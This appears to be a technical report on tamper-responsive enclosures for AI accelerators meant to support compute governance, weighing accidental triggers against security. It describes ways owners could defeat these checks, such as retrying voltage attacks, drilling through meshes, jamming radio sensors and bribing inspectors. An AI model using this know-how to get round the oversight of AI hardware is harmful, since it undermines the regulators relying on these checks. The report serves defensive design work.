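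The rack's own mass would give it some protection. Suppose that a crated rack absorbs 450 kilojoules for each degree it warms and loses 25 W for each degree of difference from the outside air. Its time constant is then

450,000 / 25 = 18,000 seconds, or five hours,

the same as that assumed for the better-insulated HSM parcel described earlier. In the same cold air, the rack would also take more than nine hours to reach −35 °C. A spare tray shipped alone has much less mass for its surface area. With a heat capacity of 14.5 kilojoules per degree and a loss of 2.3 W per degree, it would reach −35 °C in a little over three hours.

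In winter, a data centre moving a coolant-filled rack to another building would have to either drain it first or keep it above 5 or 10 °C. Draining takes time but removes liquid that could leak onto a tamper mesh during the journey.

### Months in storage

If a rack's batteries can power its tamper circuits for ten years, a year in a warehouse uses a tenth of their charge. An ordinary delivery delay would then be harmless if the batteries were new and healthy.

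Protection around a tray or a whole rack might draw much more current than an HSM. It would have a larger mesh and more sensors. At an assumed 1 milliamp, the pair of cells described earlier would last only

1,900 mAh / 1 mA = 1,900 hours, or 79 days.

A manufacturer could fit larger batteries, but they would have to survive the same heat, cold and vibration as the rack. A design that relied on a capacitor alone, with about an hour of reserve power, would lose its keys even on a road journey.

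Long storage is plausible because many data centres have to wait for a grid connection. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* lists a report that NERC sees connection delays complicating its forecasts of electricity demand. No public evidence gives a count of accelerators in warehouses, and owners have a strong reason to send expensive chips to another site that has power. Still, a delay of several months could be long enough to drain the batteries in the 79-day example.

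Spare parts may spend longer without power than racks awaiting installation. Lenovo recommends that customers who want next-business-day repairs buy spare compute and switch trays equal to 2% of their order. An operator with 1,000 GB300 racks would keep 360 spare compute trays, containing 1,440 GPUs. If a spare tray's battery ran down unnoticed, staff might replace a faulty tray with one that had already erased its device keys.

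### Repairs that look like tampering

Servicing a liquid-cooled rack involves many of the actions that tamper sensors detect, such as removing covers and lifting boards. Lenovo requires customers to have a lift, an air compressor, a coolant pump, two 30-litre tanks and a spill kit ready for each service visit. The covers on its compute trays open without tools, which speeds up repairs but would make them poorly suited to a switch that erases keys when a cover is opened.

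Few repair rates for these racks have been published, and Lenovo's advice on spares allows only a loose estimate. A 2% stock of spares could cover failures in up to 24% of trays a year if replacements for used spares took a month to arrive, or up to 8% if they took three months. A sensible operator would keep more spares than it expected to need, so the true rate is probably lower than either figure.

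How often repairs trigger a response also depends on what the tamper-responsive boundary encloses.

| Repair | Boundary around each GPU | Boundary around each tray | Boundary around the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a power shelf | No trigger | No trigger | Trigger |
| Exchange a complete tray | No trigger | No trigger unless it has a motion sensor | Trigger |
| Replace a drive, fan or network card in a tray | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger |
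| Replace a cold plate | Trigger if the boundary includes the plate | Trigger | Trigger |
| Replace a compute board | No trigger, but the GPUs leave with the board | Trigger | Trigger |

A boundary around the whole rack would be very impractical. A GB300 rack can have 18 compute trays, nine switch trays, eight power shelves and two network switches, or 37 units in total. Suppose that each unit has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year and that every repair breaches any boundary around the unit. Technicians would open the rack an average of 1.85 times a year, and each opening would erase the device keys of all 72 GPUs. If each compute tray had its own boundary instead, technicians would open an average of 0.9 trays per rack each year, and each opening would erase the keys of only four GPUs. The average number of keys erased per rack would fall from 133 a year to 3.6.

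A boundary around each GPU seems best for maintenance because a broken fan or drive would not affect it. But the chip's heat has to pass through the boundary. Suppose a designer covered the chip with a resin-coated mesh a tenth of a millimetre thick. The temperature difference across the layer is

Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*)

where *P* is the heat, *d* the thickness, *k* the thermal conductivity and *A* the area of the chip. With 1,200 W, a conductivity of 0.3 W per metre per degree and an area of 16 square centimetres, the difference would be 250 °C. No GPU could run like that.

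The designer could instead enclose the cold plate with the chip and let only the coolant pipes pass through the boundary. Staff then could not replace a leaking or blocked plate without erasing the device key. Leaving the plate outside would make repairs easier, but an attacker could also remove it and reach the top of the chip.

A repair record would not establish whether a tray was opened for an innocent reason, because the owner reports the fault, chooses the technician and has the tray during the repair.

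## Designs that tolerate accidents and what they give up

Designers can reduce the harm from accidental triggers by making sensors harder to set off or by making the response easier to reverse. Both changes can also make attacks easier, and how much easier is acceptable depends on what the protection is for.

### What the AI proposals ask of an enclosure

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose fitting AI accelerators with a processor that checks what work the accelerator does and a secure enclosure that stops the owner from interfering with the checks. Their design goals include rare false positives and compatibility with both air and liquid cooling. They roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, and 5% where regulations require the system.

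One proposal is to use different enclosures for different purposes. Tamper evidence would be enough to verify what a developer has already done, because an owner could hardly tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Guaranteeing what accelerators will do in future would require an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can extract its keys or bypass the checks.

The boundary could surround a chip, a board, a tray, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design because they don't have to fit each accelerator so closely, but they contain more parts that can fail. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen, so they suggest including spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place. At the hypothetical 5% annual failure rate used earlier, an owner who wanted 18 working compute trays after five years would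 have to start with about 23, which would far exceed a 1–2% budget.

Heat and data both have to cross the enclosure's boundary. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a probe. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer heat out through an exchanger at the boundary. A closed loop would keep leaks in the building's pipes away from the tamper circuits, but repairing a leak in the loop itself would require opening the enclosure. The high-bandwidth cables between accelerators also need openings, and their data would need encryption outside the enclosure.

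O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that even a low rate of false alerts per chip could disrupt training across thousands of chips. They suggest supplying power throughout shipment, as carriers do for refrigerated goods, and using batteries or capacitors during later power failures. Continuous power would prevent flat batteries in transit, but it would also keep the sensors active, so cold or knocks along the way could trigger them.

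These enclosures are still at the research stage. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing tamper protections have not been extensively tested with high-performance AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that secure processing on accelerators still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says full on-chip governance features are not yet available for most hardware. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. It is unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale has a tamper-responsive enclosure, partly because makers publish little about these protections.

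### Milder and slower responses

A graded response, such as IBM's use of a reset below the limit that triggers erasure, would prevent many key losses from mild overheating and voltage dips. On an accelerator, the reset would also have to stop the GPU. But each reset lets an attacker try again. Suppose a chip allows three resets a day before it locks, and a voltage attack works once in a thousand attempts. An owner who made three attempts a day would have about a two-in-three chance of breaking into one chip within a year, and could attack many chips in parallel. A lifetime limit on resets would stop this, but years of harmless power faults could also use up that limit.

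A device can also act on a warning before any reading reaches its limit. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) suggests that a failing security module copy its secrets to a running spare and then delete its own. This would help with a weak battery or a slow rise in temperature, but a GPU that loses its coolant flow may overheat within seconds. It also suits customers' data better than device keys, because a key that can move between devices no longer identifies a single device. An attacker could trigger a warning to make the module send out its secrets, so the spare would first have to prove that it was genuine and untampered.

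Requiring several sensors to agree prevents false alarms from a single faulty part. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of a false alarm during a rough delivery and a 95% chance of detecting an attack, and their errors are independent.

| Sensors needed to trigger the response | Chance of a false alarm | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 0.7% |
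| All three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Two-out-of-three voting is a weaker compromise than it looks because real errors are rarely independent. A cooling failure heats every thermometer in the tray, and a fall shakes every contact. Attackers also choose methods that affect as few sensors as possible. If a design needed both a temperature alarm and a broken mesh to trigger, someone could drill through the mesh at room temperature. Voting therefore works best among sensors of the same kind in different places, where it can rule out false alarms from a broken thermometer or a drop of condensation on one contact.

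Petrie and Aarne favour the opposite arrangement for security, a network of sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker has no single point to disable. This rule has the most false alarms in the table.

A delay before erasure gives brief disturbances time to pass. NVIDIA's four sample leak alarms all cleared within 108 seconds, so a two-minute delay would have saved the keys in each case. But the keys would stay in memory for those two minutes, whereas IBM's tamper circuit erases its memory in less than a millisecond. The device could stop the GPU and refuse to use its key during the delay, but an attacker could still find the key in memory. Long delays are more reasonable for a warm circuit board than for a broken mesh, where the delay only needs to outlast a bouncing contact.

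### Restoring keys and trust

Backups reduce the harm when an accidental trigger erases a customer's own keys, though they do not prevent the trigger. Device keys are harder to back up, because an accelerator's owner could use a copy to make false reports. The manufacturer could hold the copies instead, but anyone who stole them could then impersonate every chip it had made.

A safer approach is re-enrolment, which means inspecting the device and then giving it a new key. This can restore a device after any accidental trigger that has not damaged it permanently. It also lets the manufacturer leave the sensors off until after delivery, which avoids triggers in transit. The hardware would then need tamper-evident packaging for the journey, as Thales uses for its payShield.

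Re-enrolment could also make a compromised device look genuine. If an attacker opens a tray, adds a hidden circuit and closes it again, a new enrolment records the altered tray as normal. The inspector therefore has to find the circuit and resist bribery. Götte and Scheuermann suggest giving a trusted technician a cryptographic token to shut down one specific device during a set period, with independent witnesses if necessary.

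Inspection also takes time. If a shared cooling fault triggered the tamper sensors on all 180 compute trays in ten NVL72 racks, one inspector spending two hours on each tray would need nine working weeks to clear them.

### Leaving the decision to an inspector

Tamper-evident protection with no automatic response avoids accidental erasure. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses such protection to monitor nuclear material. According to Götte and Scheuermann, one of its metal seals has random scratches, which the agency records when it fits the seal and later checks in a laboratory.

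Inspectors would not need to examine every chip to detect widespread tampering. If an owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of a large fleet and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips have been altered, examining 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered only one chip in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.3%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting large-scale cheating than the theft of a single key. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip, but Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals.

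The attacker also has until the next inspection to work. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding continuous video and having each accelerator send frequent signals that all is well, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation. A network fault would also stop the signals, but the only consequence would be a visit.

Accidents can leave false evidence of tampering too. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes alloys that keep one shape in normal use and change permanently above a certain temperature. They need no power, so they could record heating in a warehouse or a van. But overheating from a pump failure could leave the same mark as an attacker's heat gun.

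### Enclosures that derive a key from themselves

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or enclosure with manufacturing variations that a device measures to derive a key instead of storing one. If an attacker damages the wall of a PUF enclosure, the measurements change, and so does the key. The enclosure needs no battery because memory holds no key that would have to be erased while the power is off.

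Immler and other researchers introduced one such design, B-TREPID, in 2018. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, describe it as a flexible envelope of 18.5 by 9 cm with two layers of 16 electrodes. A circuit inside measures 128 small differences in capacitance (the ability to hold charge) between electrodes. The procedure they chose for deriving a key works as follows:

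1. At the factory, the device measures the enclosure and converts the results into a string of symbols, *X*.
2. It generates a random secret, encodes it with an error-correcting code to give *C*, and stores the helper data *W* = *X* ⊕ *C*. The symbol ⊕ means a combination that reverses itself when repeated.
3. At each start, it measures the enclosure again to get *X*′ and calculates *X*′ ⊕ *W*. The result equals *C* except where *X*′ differs from *X*.
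4. The code corrects those differences and recovers the secret, which decrypts the device's other keys. If decryption fails, the device raises an alarm and erases its secrets.

This means a flat battery cannot erase the key, and neither can cold or vibration while the device is off, unless they permanently alter the enclosure. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues argue in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that battery-powered protection is more prone to false alarms in transit because conditions there are often more extreme than in operation.

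A false alarm during operation could also do less harm. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures that switch to active monitoring once the device has its key, and delete the key if they detect tampering. After a false alarm that leaves the enclosure intact, the device should be able to derive the same key at the next start, unless the designer also makes the alarm blow a fuse.

While the power is off, no sensor responds, so the attacker gains unlimited time. Security then depends on the attacker being unable to open the enclosure without changing its measurements.

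### When drift destroys the key

Immler and colleagues built and measured 115 covers made from standard flexible circuit board. At room temperature, the average error rate was at most 0.1% per measurement. If the errors are independent, at least one of the 128 measurements would be wrong in up to 12% of starts, so without error correction the device could erase its secrets after only a few restarts.

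Temperature makes the problem worse. The researchers tested the covers from −20 to +60 °C, and Garb and colleagues used these data to compare readings at 20 and 60 °C. After they corrected for shifts shared by groups of electrodes, most values still differed by up to 700 units, and the largest difference was 1,500. In Immler and colleagues' calculation of the error rate, each symbol covers about 850 units. A shift of about 425 units therefore moves a value from the middle of one symbol's range into the next, so heat alone can corrupt several symbols.

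The code has to correct this drift without also correcting the errors caused by an attack. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys at least two electrodes. In Garb and colleagues' data, drilling increased the standard deviation of the readings by 787 units, compared with about 207 for heating. The two can be told apart on average, but a smaller hole would be harder to distinguish from a rise in temperature. One earlier method corrects only small errors, which are more likely to come from drift. Garb and colleagues instead designed a code that recovers the secret after ordinary drift, but an attacker who has drilled through the enclosure must still guess the equivalent of a 100-bit key.

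Stronger protection may require a finer or larger enclosure. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculate that 128-bit security would take at least 459 measurements in one practical case, about 3.6 times as many as these covers provide. They give targets for failed key recovery of one in a million or even one in a billion. For 100,000 enclosures that restart once a week, the first target would mean about five failures a year and the second about one every 200 years. These figures are based on design targets, not counts of false alarms in service.

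AI racks could easily exceed the tested temperatures. The return coolant in a GB200 rack can reach 65 °C in normal use, and the earlier pump-failure estimate put the cold plate at 86 °C. A device that restarted while still hot might derive the wrong key and erase its secrets, even though nobody had touched it. It would be safer for the device to wait for the enclosure to cool before trying again. But unlimited retries would let an attacker repair a damaged enclosure little by little until the device derived the right key.

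Waiting does not reverse permanent changes. Immler and colleagues attributed unusual readings from a few of their covers to tiny cracks at sharp bends in the copper tracks. Years of heating and cooling might extend such cracks. A device could warn its owner when it had to correct more errors than usual, leaving time to re-enrol it. Garb and colleagues' procedure allows a second enrolment, for example after transport, because the secret comes from a random number rather than the enclosure.

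### Radio inside a server

Radio can monitor a whole server without a mesh. A transmitter sends signals between antennas inside a metal case, where they reflect off the walls and components. Opening the case or inserting a probe changes the reflections, but a fan, a warm component or a cable that moves can change them too.

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested this in a working Dell server for ten days. They switched the processors between idle and full load about every three hours, while a robot repeatedly lowered a needle 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm. Beforehand, they took 300 readings under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

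With the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarms, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. All the positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, so the results are weak evidence about attacks elsewhere in the case.

Staat and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence from the absence of false alarms. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm in one server would be statistically compatible with a true rate of one every three or four days. They also note that they did not test the system under the temperatures, humidity and shocks of shipping. The system needs a battery because any loss of power has to count as possible tampering. Operators can record a new reference after an authorised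 repair.

A later experiment shows how much a harmless change can matter. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) used a much narrower radio band and a thinner needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer. They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors, which they could adjust to change how radio waves travelled through the case.

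| Reflectors | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Off | Set with the fan off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random settings | On | Set with the fan off | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random settings | On | Set with the fan on | 0% | 77.0% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Set with the fan off | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Set with the fan on | 0% | 22.8% |

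Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms but missed more than three-quarters of the needles. Tuning the reflectors worked far better and did not create an obvious blind spot near the fan. But with a 2.4% false-alarm rate, a system that took one reading a second would raise a false alarm about every 42 seconds. The zero in the last row comes from so few readings that the true rate could still be around 1%.

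Rubin racks have no fans to disturb the radio signal, but their coolant and flexible hoses could. A radio system tuned while a rack was dry might respond differently once technicians filled it with coolant. An outsider might also be able to jam the signal. Jamming doesn't reveal any keys, but Staat and colleagues point out that it triggers the tamper response.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann's module surrounds a stationary computer with a rotating mesh. An attacker would have to stop the mesh or build a robot that turned with it. The motion makes the mesh much harder to attack, so its conductors can be coarser than in an ordinary HSM, and gaps between them can let cooling air through.

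An accelerometer on the mesh checks that it is still turning. At a distance *r* from the axis and a rotation speed *ω*, it measures

*a* = *ω*² × *r*.

At 1,000 revolutions a minute and a radius of 10 centimetres, the centripetal acceleration is about 110 times gravity. At half that speed it is still about 28 times gravity, which is more than a person could tolerate while trying to turn with the mesh, so the alarm limit can be well below the normal reading.

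Götte and Scheuermann argue that ordinary vibration is unlikely to cause a false alarm. They cite peak accelerations of about 0.3 times gravity for the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and more than 10 times gravity for a car crash at 30 km/h. Their argument rests on comparing magnitudes rather than on a vibration test. Short knocks can be much stronger. The Dell server mentioned earlier can withstand 71 times gravity for 2 milliseconds in storage. Averaging the reading over one full turn, which takes 60 milliseconds, would reduce that shock to about 1.5 times gravity, but the sensor would then take longer to detect an attacker braking the mesh.

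The motor adds new causes of accidental triggering, including worn bearings and power loss. Götte and Scheuermann assume that it draws 10 watts. At that power, a large laptop battery would last ten hours, so a two-day delivery would need at least five such batteries.

The design suits a separate server better than an accelerator tray. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a computer behind a thermally conductive resin layer could dissipate only about 30 watts, compared with a theoretical 600 watts for a conventional cooler in moving air. A single GB200 GPU can give off 1,200 watts. Coolant pipes would have to enter through the hollow shaft, which is already a weak point in the prototype. A drum rotating around a 45-centimetre-wide tray would also have to be at least 45 centimetres across, roughly ten times the tray's height.

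### The case for permanent disablement

Any tamper response that allows recovery also lets an attacker try again. Suppose that an attack on the enclosure works 1% of the time and that an accelerator chip costs $30,000. If every failure destroys the chip, the attacker loses an average of 99 chips, worth about $3 million, before the first success. If the chip recovers after each failure, the attacker loses only time. Destruction gives less protection once the attacker has perfected the method, although O'Gara and colleagues note that each new generation of accelerators could make the attacker start again.

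Permanent disablement is most useful against an owner who no longer cares about detection, such as a government that has openly abandoned an agreement and could refuse inspections and ignore missing signals. Erasing a device's key would stop its chips from proving they were genuine, but they could still train models unless they needed that key to run. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting firmware that the accelerator needs, so that damage to a PUF enclosure would make the accelerator unusable. They warn that this may not be enough, because one employee who leaked the firmware could unlock every device.

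Three proposed methods could disable the chip itself. A capacitor could apply a damaging voltage to it, which would suit existing designs. Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects, could make the circuits unusable, but the manufacturer would have to build them into the chip. A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns intensely, could destroy parts of the chip with heat.

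### The case against it

An accident could trigger any of these mechanisms. If a shared cooling fault destroyed all 720 GPUs in ten racks, replacing them would cost $21.6 million at the same assumed price, and training might stop for months while the owner waited for new ones. Saboteurs could also exploit the tamper protection to cause the same damage on purpose by stopping a pump or jamming a radio sensor, without extracting any keys.

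Petrie and Aarne's cost budget roughly limits how often accidental triggering could destroy a chip. If replacing destroyed chips used the whole 1–2% budget over an accelerator's five-year life, at most 0.2–0.4% of chips could be destroyed by accident each year. A 5% budget would allow 1% a year. These limits leave no money for the enclosure or anything else besides replacement hardware. No published test appears to show that a tamper-responsive accelerator could meet them.

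Harsh responses can also weaken detection. A manufacturer that had to replace every chip destroyed by accident would have good reason to set wider limits, and wider limits can miss attacks. In the radio experiment, a threshold high enough to ignore the fan missed 77% of the needles. A sensitive sensor with a reversible response might stop more attacks than one that destroys the chip but rarely triggers.

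Some proposals would disable accelerators without relying on a tamper alarm. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of security blocks spread throughout a chip that would let it work only with outside authorisation. Heat or a coolant leak would not cancel the authorisation, and a chip that stopped because its authorisation was late could restart when a new one arrived. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks themselves. But a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, and older accelerators without the blocks would remain in use even longer.

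A designer could also reserve destruction for signs of physical penetration and respond to heat or voltage faults by stopping the GPU and locking the key until an inspection. This would spare most accelerators in a cooling failure or power fault. However, the destructive circuit would have to work at any temperature or voltage an attacker could produce, or the attacker could disable it before drilling. Coolant on a mesh connector could also be mistaken for penetration and trigger the destruction of a working chip. Requiring a second sign of entry, such as a switch that detects an opened case, would prevent some of these losses, but an attacker who drilled through the mesh without opening the case would then face only the reversible lock.
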